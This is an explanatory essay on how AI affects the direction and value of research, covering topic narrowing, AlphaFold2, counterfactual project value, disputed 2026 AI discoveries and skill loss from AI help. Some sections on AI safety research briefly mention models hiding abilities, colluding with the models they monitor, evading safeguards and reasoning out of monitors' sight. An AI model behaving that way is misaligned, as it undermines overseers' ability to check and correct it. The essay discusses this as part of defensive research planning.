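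Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be accepted. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge quality by good prose may rely more on authors' reputations. That could favour established lines of work, although the study didn't test this.

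Their evidence on reading suggests the opposite. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were 0.38 years newer and slightly less cited. The launch of Bing's AI search in February 2023 provides a better test, because its date didn't depend on any researcher's productivity. After the launch, readers who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than those who came through Google, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited.

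This finding counts against the fear that language models lead everyone to the same famous papers. But researchers can read more widely and still run the same experiments as each other, and the study didn't measure how varied their experimental designs were.

### Four explanations for narrowing

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI suggests similar designs | Narrowing starts or speeds up after late 2022, among people who ask models what to study or how |
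| AI works best where data are plentiful | Research moves towards data-rich topics, and moves back if neglected topics get good data |
| Careers reward popular topics | Any successful method draws a crowd, whether or not it involves AI |
| Narrowing came first | The trend predates AI use and doesn't change when use spreads |

More than one of these can be true. For example, a career incentive could draw people to a topic, and the study design a model suggests by default could then make their studies alike.

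The narrowing in computer science began too early for chatbots to have started it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers, using a distance from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no overlap). In computer science, the average distance fell by about 0.0019 a year from 2015 to 2022 and by about 0.0011 a year afterwards, so topics were still converging, but more slowly.

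In the health and life sciences, the decline seemed to speed up after 2022. But journals had also been adding standard statements about licences and authors' contributions, and removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline. The study had only three years of data after 2022, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of language models. Bao and colleagues found mixed trends in medicine since ChatGPT, which don't settle whether there was such an effect.

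Career incentives fit the longer history better. Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in new ideas in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy, a non-AI method of imaging proteins that was developed in academic laboratories. If AI papers bring more citations and faster promotion, as Hao and colleagues' figures suggest, researchers have a reason to crowd into the same areas even without advice from a model.

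Peer review could strengthen that incentive. Lu and colleagues simulated a conference rule under which people who submit more papers also review more. Accepted papers came to cluster around the tastes of the five most prolific of the 100 researchers. But the simulated reviewers penalised distance from their own interests 7.5 times as heavily as low quality, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible.

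### AlphaFold as a test of the data explanation

Hao and colleagues favour the data explanation. AI use was more common in topics with abundant data and almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. This is only a correlation, but the release of AlphaFold2 in 2021 created something closer to an experiment. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. It was trained on proteins that laboratories had already studied, but it supplied predictions for millions they hadn't.

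Three teams used this event and reached different conclusions:

- Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins according to how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicted with confidence. For a fully covered protein, laboratories deposited 41% more experimental structures overall and 64% more follow-ups on proteins already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and those that did appear were closer to known proteins.
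- Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after the release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins with confident predictions.
- Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories went on solving structures at almost the same rate as before, but that the proteins biologists wrote papers about changed. Basic research on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold2 rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on those that had one. Early drug research showed no such shift.

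Hill and Stein's results needn't contradict Mohnen and Gans's. The 41% compares proteins with more and less coverage, so it is possible even if the total number of structures hardly changed. Biologists can also use a predicted structure to study a neglected protein without solving the structure in a laboratory. Mohnen and Gans's disagreement with Sun and colleagues about novel proteins is harder to resolve. Part of it may come from definitions. Sun and colleagues call a protein novel if no earlier one belongs to the same cluster. The clusters are based on a 70% match in sequence, so a moderately close relative of a known protein can qualify as novel. Mohnen and Gans would place the same protein near existing knowledge. The baselines differ too, since a share that stops falling is above its earlier trend even though it hasn't risen.

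In a model by Sun and colleagues, whether a tool draws researchers to unfamiliar problems depends on how much it raises the chance of success on them relative to familiar ones. Suppose success on a familiar protein is worth 1 and success on an unfamiliar one is worth 5, with chances of 50% and 5%. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.25, so a researcher picks the familiar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 60% and 15% changes the expected values to 0.6 and 0.75, and the researcher switches. A tool that raises them to 80% and 6% changes the values to 0.8 and 0.3, which strengthens the preference for the familiar protein.

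The evidence on AlphaFold2 suggests that an AI tool trained on well-studied cases doesn't necessarily keep researchers working on those cases. But AlphaFold2 doesn't propose research questions or designs, so this evidence doesn't test whether language models make research designs more alike.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be a randomised trial run by a research funder. It would invite groups of specialists to propose studies and vary three things:

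1. Some groups get a model that suggests questions and designs, some get one that only edits text and writes code, and some get none.
2. Half of the groups also receive good data on neglected topics.
3. Half know that a lottery among sound proposals will decide who gets the money, and the rest know that reviewers will rank the proposals.

If models' suggestions cause narrowing, groups that receive them should produce more similar designs than groups with the editing model. If a lack of data is the cause, supplying the data should draw AI users to the neglected topics. If careers are the cause, the lottery groups should produce more varied designs whether or not they use AI. If the field was already narrow for other reasons, designs from the groups without AI should be about as similar to each other as designs from the other groups.

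The trial would be large, because each group yields only one diversity score. Testing twelve combinations, with ten groups of 20 people for each, would take 2,400 researchers. A cheaper option is to compare universities that gained access to a model at different times, much as Kusumegi and colleagues used the launch of Bing's AI search. That could estimate the overall effect of access, but it couldn't separate the effect of help with design from the effect of help with writing.

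### When concentration is efficient

Narrowing can benefit a field. When a method has just begun to work, many problems that it could solve are still open, and moving people to it can be the best use of their time. If 100 teams each try one problem, a new method that succeeds 30% of the time would solve 30 problems, while an old one that succeeds 5% of the time would solve five. Teams working on overlapping projects can also check each other's results. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated attention can help replication and speed up practical solutions.

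This advantage shrinks as the easier problems run out, and by then the field may have lost the people who knew the alternatives. Lu and colleagues use this point to answer the efficiency argument. They don't object to a field exploiting its best method, as long as it keeps enough variety to build the next one. Their best example is deep learning, which grew out of an approach that most of the field had discarded decades earlier.

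Their data don't show that computer science has lost that variety. If AI's share of papers rises from 40% to 55%, the number of non-AI papers still grows as long as total output rises by more than a third. A growing field can therefore become more concentrated while more people work on the alternatives. Concentration also didn't prevent the next advance on Lu and colleagues' list, large language models, which arrived five years after the narrowing began. But these models were built on the Transformer, so they are weak evidence that the field could still produce a successor to it.

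## Estimating what a research project adds that others would not

When researchers in a field concentrate on a few topics, each new study risks repeating what another team was about to do. Researchers choosing a project therefore need to estimate its counterfactual value, which depends on what other people and AI systems would do if the project didn't go ahead.

### Success, benefit and time saved

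Someone would eventually make most discoveries anyway, so a project usually adds value by bringing a result forward. Let *p* be the chance that the project succeeds, *b* the benefit of having the result for a year, and *T* the number of years by which the project brings it forward. The counterfactual value is then roughly

$$V = p \times b \times T$$

Suppose an obvious experiment has a 90% chance of success, but another team would get the same result three months later. An unusual experiment has a 20% chance of success, but nobody else would get its result for another five years. If the two results are equally useful, the obvious experiment adds an expected 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 years of benefit and the unusual one adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 year, more than four times as much.

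A large enough change to any one of the numbers reverses the ranking:

| Assumption | Obvious experiment | Unusual experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| The other team would take 14 months over the obvious experiment | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| The unusual experiment has a 4% chance of success | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Someone else would get the unusual result in one year | 0.225 | 0.20 |
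| The obvious result is five times as useful | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The time each experiment takes can also reverse the comparison. If the unusual experiment takes a year and an obvious one takes two weeks, a researcher who finds five obvious experiments of this quality in a year does slightly better by running those five.

*T* is the hardest number to estimate, because researchers seldom know who else is working on an idea. If the idea came from a language model, they should probably assume that *T* is short. For example, if 500 researchers ask a model similar questions and 2% of them get the same suggestion, ten researchers have it.

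The chance of success and the time saved can also be linked. If an unusual project succeeds only because a new tool has made it easy, others with the same tool would soon have succeeded too. *T* should therefore be the average time saved if the project succeeds. The formula also gives failed projects no value, although publishing a failure can save other teams from repeating it.

### Why a less promising approach can add more

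The value of joining a line of research depends on how many people are already pursuing it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build physical models by guesswork. A chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method and never find the structure, which only model-building would have revealed.

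One of Kitcher's formulas for the chance that method *i* succeeds with *n* people working on it is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where *p*ᵢ is the method's chance with unlimited people and *k* is how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can work, so their chances add up.

Suppose X-rays would have a 60% chance of success with unlimited people, model-building would have a 30% chance, and *k* is 0.2. The first person to use X-rays adds 10.9 percentage points to the community's chance of success, and the first to build models adds 5.4. If ten people already use X-rays, an eleventh would add only 1.5 points by joining them but 5.4 by being the first to build models. Once four people use X-rays, a newcomer adds more by being the first to build models than by joining them.

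For a community of *N* people, the best number to put on X-rays is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

With ten people this gives 6.7, so seven should use X-rays and three should build models. Their joint chance of success is then 58.7%, compared with 51.9% if all ten use X-rays.

Career incentives can draw people to popular topics, but they can also push some of them away once a topic is crowded. Kitcher supposes that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 5.2% chance of the prize, while someone who switches to building models has a 5.4% chance. One person would therefore switch, which raises the community's chance of finding the structure to 55.5% and achieves about half of the possible gain. A second person would reduce their own chance of the prize by switching too.

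The argument for choosing a neglected approach is weaker if the approach needs a team. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until enough people join. If each method needs ten people to reach its full potential, his second formula implies that a lone model-builder adds only 0.8 points, while the ninth person on X-rays adds 4.6. Five people who start building models together add 15 points. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole group at once.

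Neglect alone doesn't make an approach worthwhile. In the first example, model-building would be a better choice than X-rays for the eleventh researcher only if it had at least an 8% chance of success with unlimited people. Kitcher assumes that scientists know such probabilities, which he acknowledges is an idealisation. The assumption is least realistic for unusual ideas, since there are few similar projects to judge them by.

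Cheap AI agents make any easily automated method more likely to be crowded. If hundreds of agents are already trying variations on the standard method, one more person trying it adds almost nothing. But someone could also tell the agents to try the neglected method, and then that person's contribution may be choosing the method rather than carrying it out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The value of a discovery can be hard to estimate even afterward. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups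 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

By Alpöge's account, he and Claude both made important contributions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

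This is strong evidence that AI can do highly original work. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In August, Claude had already produced a result about the function that the Riemann hypothesis describes. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that James Maynard of Oxford said it seemed to supply the "new real idea" that the problem needed.

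The problem was also unusually well posed. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement for over 160 years, and a computer could check whether a proof was complete. Claude didn't have to decide what was worth proving or what would count as success, decisions that agents handled badly when they worked on open research questions.

Estimating *T* is much harder. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post saying that forecasters still expected one in 2035 a week before the announcement. The proof came 24 years before the first date and nine years before the second. But these forecasts are a poor guide to when someone else would have proved the hypothesis, because they were about when anyone would prove it and evidently underestimated how quickly AI was improving.

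OpenAI may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (Roberts) reports that the company released more than 350 mathematical findings on October 6. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a single model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. If OpenAI would have proved the full hypothesis within a year, Alpöge and Claude's work is worth at most 1/24 of what Tao's date implies. The weaker result doesn't show that OpenAI would have managed this, but it makes a gap of 24 years very hard to believe.

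There is less reason to think that a proof without AI was imminent. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem without AI. Masullo says the 940-page draft is far from ready. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* adds that several people have since used AI to find potential problems in the draft.

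The benefit per year is also uncertain. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and had proved many results that assume it, so much of the benefit will come from understanding why it is true. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account by December. Someone who explains the proof could therefore still add a great deal, unless AI soon writes a good explanation.

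### Disputes over Navier–Stokes and a CRISPR-like enzyme

Other AI discoveries in 2026 came so close to competing work that people disagree about who deserves credit. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had proved that the related Euler equations can break down. Quanta Magazine dates their proof to a few days before August 23.

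Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the previous week and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and, according to Scientific American, said that an internal model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times. The general approach, called forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

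Who is right matters a lot for credit but much less for *T*. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's result depended on his work with Alpöge. If Bubeck is right, two teams reached closely related results separately within weeks. In either case, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20, so OpenAI probably brought the discovery forward by less than three months. The true figure could be higher if OpenAI's announcement helped or hurried Alpöge and Buckmaster.

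Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had found a CRISPR-like enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

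Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, the agents brought the discovery forward only by however long the Copenhagen team would have taken to publish. Outsiders couldn't have known this from the literature, because the Copenhagen team hadn't published its work.

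### Leaving work until AI can speed it up

When AI safety researchers estimate what a project adds, they have to consider whether future AI systems, as well as rival teams, would do the same work. Some argue for postponing certain empirical projects until AI can do much of the work. This argument holds only if AI can speed the project up a lot and people don't need the result to use that AI safely.

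Suppose a project takes two years now, and in two years AI will make the same work ten times faster. A team that starts now finishes after two years, and a team that waits finishes after 2.2 years. The first team's two years of work bring the result forward by about ten weeks. If the faster AI is five years away, the same work brings the result forward by 3.2 years. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on forecasts of when AI will be able to help.

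Research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means looking inside a model for signs that it is producing an answer for unusual reasons, might be postponed because much of it consists of experiments that AI could run. Control evaluations, however, are needed early, because it would be risky to hand safety research over to AI without testing whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. It may also be worth working now on definitions, such as what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, if AI can later search for explanations that fit them.

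There are several reasons to be cautious about waiting. People often develop definitions by running experiments, so postponing the experiments could delay the conceptual work too. Doing a task by hand also teaches researchers how to automate it. And AI may speed up the development of more capable systems before it speeds up safety research, because capability work tends to have clearer metrics. A team that waited would then finish sooner after starting, but its result might still come too late.

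Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, forecasts which tasks AI will take over first. In March 2026, he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. But he expected it to provide only about a twofold improvement over 18 months in turning vague concerns into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to test for it. Africa recommends that funders stop paying people to carry out specified experiments and instead support those who are good at choosing directions.

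Agents have succeeded on alignment problems that have a score, which fits part of this forecast. But Africa admits that the quantitative evidence on formalising questions is thin, and he lists possible breakthroughs that could suddenly make formalising them easier to automate.

### Starting work that AI could continue

Another strategy is to begin ambitious research that people couldn't finish in time, so that AI can continue it later. How much this helps depends on what AI would do without the human start. Suppose a theory needs 20 steps, and each step takes people a year but takes a later AI two weeks. If the AI would have completed the first three steps itself, three years of human work saves it only six weeks. But if it would never have pursued that direction, the human work could be the reason the theory gets developed at all.

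Someone also has to run the AI on that research. Researchers may need to convince a few companies that the direction is promising if those companies control most of the computing power, but they can continue the work themselves if outsiders can keep using models nearly as good as the best ones. In either case, a written account of the definitions, failed attempts and next problems would be much more useful to an AI than three years of private intuition.

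### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways in which human work could combine with AI work. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain total amount of research, and people and AI each supply some of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI researchers, so better human understanding makes all of the AI's work more useful. If *H* is the human contribution and *A* the AI contribution, total progress is

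$$R_{\text{add}} = H + A \qquad\qquad R_{\text{mult}} = H \times A$$

Suppose *A* is 100 and a year of study raises *H* from 10 to 11. Progress rises by 0.9% in the additive model, from 110 to 111, and by 10% in the multiplicative model, from 1,000 to 1,100. The units are arbitrary, but the example shows why people who expect AI to do most of the research can still disagree about the value of human work now.

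The multiplicative model also changes how to count a project's benefits. An AI might reproduce a paper's result in a day, which would make *T* tiny. But the researchers may have learned to recognise misleading results, a skill that stays useful when they supervise the AI. A project can therefore be worth doing for what its authors learn, even if someone else would soon have published the same finding.

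A reader of the article replied that work on scalable oversight would help more than becoming an expert in one problem. Scalable oversight helps people check AI work that they couldn't easily check alone, for example by having models debate each other. The reader expected that human supervision would not limit research progress for long, but that poor oversight could stop people from using the most capable models at all. Better oversight would also help with every research problem, not only the expert's own.

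The article objects that nobody can measure whether a new technique lets people use a stronger model at the same risk of catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of precise risk estimates, but the case for oversight doesn't depend on them. As the reader pointed out, a safety team can still compare how worried it is about two plans.

Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from researchers' ideas, which is some reason to doubt the multiplicative model for problems with a clear score. But people still had to choose good benchmarks for those agents, so human understanding may matter more in deciding what to measure than in suggesting how to improve the score.

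### Clear feedback and conceptual work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a measurement shows whether a method has improved. In ordinary empirical science, researchers have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or deciding which threats matter most, they judge answers mainly by thinking and arguing about them.

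Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual work, because people have a poor record of agreeing on it. In the formula, *T* may be longer for conceptual projects than for projects whose results can be scored, because AI will take longer to do conceptual projects reliably. But it is harder to estimate a conceptual project's chance of success, or to know afterwards whether it succeeded.

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they meant to prove. The people checking the Riemann proof could compare Alpöge's theorem with a standard statement of the hypothesis. No such statement exists for "this model will not deceive its users", so a computer could verify a proof about deception that uses the wrong definition.

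The distinction doesn't mean that people should do only conceptual work. Carlsmith thinks automated empirical research could test ways of evaluating conceptual arguments, including debate between models and methods for detecting models that deliberately mislead people. If this succeeds, AI could start doing conceptual work sooner. He also notes that conceptual research might be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

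Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as top human alignment experts without first making major conceptual advances. If he is right, people can leave much of the conceptual work to those systems. Otherwise, empirical research could speed up while the conceptual advances it depends on still come from a small number of people.

### Automating safety work now

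The case for waiting assumes that safety researchers will be ready to use better AI when it arrives. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, argues that they need to prepare in advance. He distinguishes between automating a procedure that people have designed and automating research itself, including the ideas. At the time, he thought that AI could already carry out much of the work in human-designed procedures, but he was sceptical about automating research itself. The agents that later fixed known faults in small models show how quickly automated research has advanced on problems where results can be scored.

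Hobbhahn's example of preparation is a system for monitoring AI agents. Before a new model comes out, researchers build tests for whether it hides its abilities, would collude with the models it monitors, or is badly misaligned. When the model arrives, they run the tests and, if it passes, start using it as a monitor immediately. Researchers can also write detailed project proposals for AI to carry out later, along with measurements for judging the results.

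Better AI can't speed up some kinds of preparation much. Improving the physical security of computer hardware can take months or years, and so can changing a company's habits or persuading it to reserve computing power for safety. These tasks have a longer *T* than their lack of originality would suggest, because a later AI couldn't make up the lost time.

Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to replace almost all of this preparatory work, but he still considers it valuable because a lead of a few months could let researchers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. A constant *b* is misleading here. If a safety result is 20 times as useful during one critical year as in an ordinary year, getting it three months sooner in that year is worth 0.9 × 20 × 0.25 = 4.5, compared with 1 for the unusual experiment.

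One objection in the replies is that automating experiments without better theory could help start rapid AI self-improvement before anyone knows how to make the resulting systems safe. This objection is most serious for tools that speed up capability research as well as safety research, and less serious for a narrow procedure such as testing a monitor for collusion.

### Obvious experiments that nobody has run

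The best reply to people who prize originality is that many obvious experiments remain undone. Matolcsi, in *Someone should do the obvious experiments and replications*, gives three examples by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

- Greenblatt tested whether recent models answer better when they first process filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. Earlier models had not benefited from them.
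- He tested whether models can combine two or three facts without writing down intermediate steps, which earlier models had found difficult.
- He measured how long a task, judged by the time people need for it, models can complete without writing out their reasoning.

All three concern what models can do without leaving reasoning that people could monitor. The first two largely repeated well-known experiments on newer models, which did better than the old results suggested. Anyone who relied on the old results would have underestimated how much reasoning models can do that people can't monitor.

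Matolcsi thinks the experiments were obvious in hindsight and, as far as he can tell, didn't require special expertise in machine learning. Yet nobody ran them until a leading researcher did. An experiment can be obvious to everyone and still have a long *T*, because many people could run it but few plan to.

Suppose 20 teams could run an experiment, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them runs it in the first year is 36% (0.95²⁰), and the average wait is almost a year. If the experiment has a 90% chance of success, one more team that runs it immediately adds about 0.88 years of benefit. That is nearly four times the original estimate for the obvious experiment and close to the value of the unusual one.

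Career incentives may explain why researchers put off such experiments. One person who had helped with hiring told Matolcsi that replications wouldn't have counted as strong evidence of research skill. Others disagreed, and one thought a strong participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, could complete two to five projects like Greenblatt's during the programme. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has said he would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that replicated important safety papers.

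Greenblatt's examples may make replication look more valuable than it usually is. He probably chose experiments likely to give interesting results, and people remember replications that overturn an earlier finding more readily than those that confirm it. A confirmation is still useful if people rely on the original result, but its benefit per year may be small when nobody doubted that result.

A follow-up experiment that models can predict may still be worth running, because there may be no one working on it. A researcher can estimate *T* better by asking the few teams most likely to run the experiment whether they plan to.

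Coding agents could shorten these waits. Another reply to Matolcsi suggested that a replication organisation should focus on automating simple experiments, and predicted that models would manage ones like Greenblatt's within a generation or two. Once agents can repeat a famous experiment on every new model at release, repeating it by hand will add little. Until someone sets that up, the obvious experiment may go undone for another year.

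## What research done without AI contributes

Unassisted research, in which people choose the question and the design without AI suggestions, is often slower than research done with AI. It could still be worth doing because its errors may differ from those in AI-assisted studies, the people who do it may learn more, and it provides a comparison for AI-assisted work.

### Independent errors

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same effect, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

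$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right)$$

Extra studies shrink only the first term in the brackets. With 100 studies and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ². The average of *m* independent studies has a variance of σ²/*m*, so the 100 studies reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.307, or about 3.3, independent ones would. The table gives the equivalent number of independent studies for other cases.

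| Correlation between errors | 10 studies are worth | 100 studies are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose those 100 studies all used AI, and one more team works unassisted, with an error that has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the other studies' errors. If readers give its result the best possible weight, about 19%, the whole set is worth 3.7 independent studies instead of 3.3. No number of extra AI-assisted studies could achieve that. But readers who simply average all 101 results give the unassisted one a weight of 1% and lose nearly all of the gain.

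The gain also disappears if the unassisted team makes the same mistakes as everyone else, which is quite possible because human researchers have similar training and follow the same fashions. In the finance studies, the human teams and the AI agents each had a favourite method as a group, so the analysts within each group were not independent. Combining the two groups would still help because their favourite methods differed.

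For a large set of studies, half of them AI-assisted and half unassisted, the variance of the average approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(\rho_{A} + \rho_{H} + 2\rho_{AH}\right)$$

where the three correlations are within the AI-assisted group, within the unassisted group and between the two. If both groups have an internal correlation of 0.3 and the correlation between them is 0.1, the set is worth five independent studies. If the correlation between them is also 0.3, it is worth 3.3, the same as either group alone. Unassisted researchers therefore don't have to be more varied than AI users to be useful, as long as they go wrong in different ways.

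The real correlations between errors are unknown. On the immigration question, Claude Code's specifications resembled human ones less than human teams' specifications resembled each other, so its errors may also differ from theirs. But two analyses can share most of their choices and still have very different errors. To measure the correlations directly, researchers would have to plant known effects in many artificial datasets, give them to teams with and without AI, and compare each team's estimates with the planted effects.

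### Creativity after the AI is removed

The argument about skill is that people who let AI do part of their thinking get less practice at it. Experiments can test this by giving some participants AI help, then taking it away and comparing their work with that of people who never had it.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In one experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. During the first three rounds, a control group worked alone, a second group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, and a third saw seven general strategies for finding uses. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round alone.

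In that round, the people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were significantly less original than the control group's, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure.

The other experiment gave 640 people three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them ("book"). GPT-4o gave some people its answer and coached others by listing associated words. In the final rounds, which were done without AI, the coached group's accuracy was 10.6 points below the control group's (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). Again, the group that had received answers did not differ significantly from the control group.

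Coaching did more harm than answers, which is odd because one would expect people to learn more when they have to finish the job themselves. The coaching took longer to read, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this may have left those participants more tired by the end. Each experiment lasted only 10 to 12 minutes, so the results concern an after-effect of using AI and provide little evidence about how years of use would affect a researcher.

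### Learning a new programming tool

A study of professional skill is closer to research work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

Developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the study. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations. The group with AI didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the errors that the group without AI had to fix. They add that people also need debugging skills to catch mistakes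 in code written by AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four developers who only pasted in its code averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may have been more curious to begin with.

### Newer results, and one that disagrees

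Three more experiments found that the benefit of AI help didn't last:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave 191 of 354 people access to GPT-5 for 12 problems on fractions, then removed it without warning for three more. They did worse on those than the people who had worked alone throughout, and gave up more readily.
- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI advice ended with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people playing alone. In later rounds without advice, they had no reliable advantage, yet they still rated their own performance higher.
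- *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in an exam without it.

In the board-game study, people who did better with advice tended to do worse without it (correlation of −0.31). Following the advice more closely may have led them to learn less, or they may have followed it more closely because they were weaker players.

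AI use doesn't always harm learning. In a trial described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with unrestricted AI scored 0.04 standard deviations above the control group in an unassisted exam, and students with guided access scored 0.12 below it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even in Bastani and colleagues' trial, an AI tutor with built-in teaching safeguards avoided most of the loss, according to *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026).

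There is fairly good evidence that people learn less from short tasks with right answers when AI does the work for them. None of these experiments asked working researchers to design a study, so applying their results to research taste is an extrapolation.

### Researchers in training

The extrapolation is most plausible for doctoral students, because their projects are meant to produce researchers as well as results. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* makes this point and adds that AI help may affect the two purposes differently. A student whose agent runs a regression in ten minutes has the result, but may not have spent a week thinking about whether the regression made sense. Before coding agents, people had a reason to think about that first, because building an analysis took so much work.

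*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people, about 85% graduate students and the rest postdocs. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could now do it easily, but the respondent gained a project and a mentor from it, and wants supervisors to keep giving students such problems.

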